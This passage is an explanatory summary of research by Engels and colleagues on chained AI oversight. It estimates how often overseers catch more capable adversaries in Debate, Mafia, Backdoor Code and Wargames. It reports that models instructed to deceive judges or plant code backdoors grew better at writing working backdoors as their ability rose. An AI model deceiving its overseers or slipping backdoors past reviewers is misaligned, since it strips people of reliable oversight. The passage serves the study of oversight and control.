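An overseer rated 400 points behind therefore wins one time in 11. The researchers fitted lines showing how each rating rises with a model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They then multiplied the success probabilities of all the links in a chain, since one failure breaks it.

Adding steps helps only if the overseer has an advantage over an adversary of equal ability. Suppose that advantage is 400 points and both ratings rise one for one with general ability. Overseeing an adversary whose general ability is 400 points higher then succeeds 50% of the time in a single step. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all succeed 52% of the time. Without the advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps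 both succeed 6% of the time.

When the final model's general ability was 400 points above the first overseer's, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate result is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random would almost never win.

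How the ratings change with ability may be more useful than the percentages. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, ability helped attackers more than reviewers, mainly because stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. Their estimates rest on the strong assumptions that the fitted lines continue for stronger models and that the links in a chain succeed or fail independently. In practice, an overseer that misses a problem may pass the same blind spot on to the model it approves. The adversaries were ordinary models following instructions to deceive, and people could often spot their backdoors easily. Each game also fixed what the overseer could see, so a chain whose overseers can open the full record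 of the next model's work might do better than estimated.
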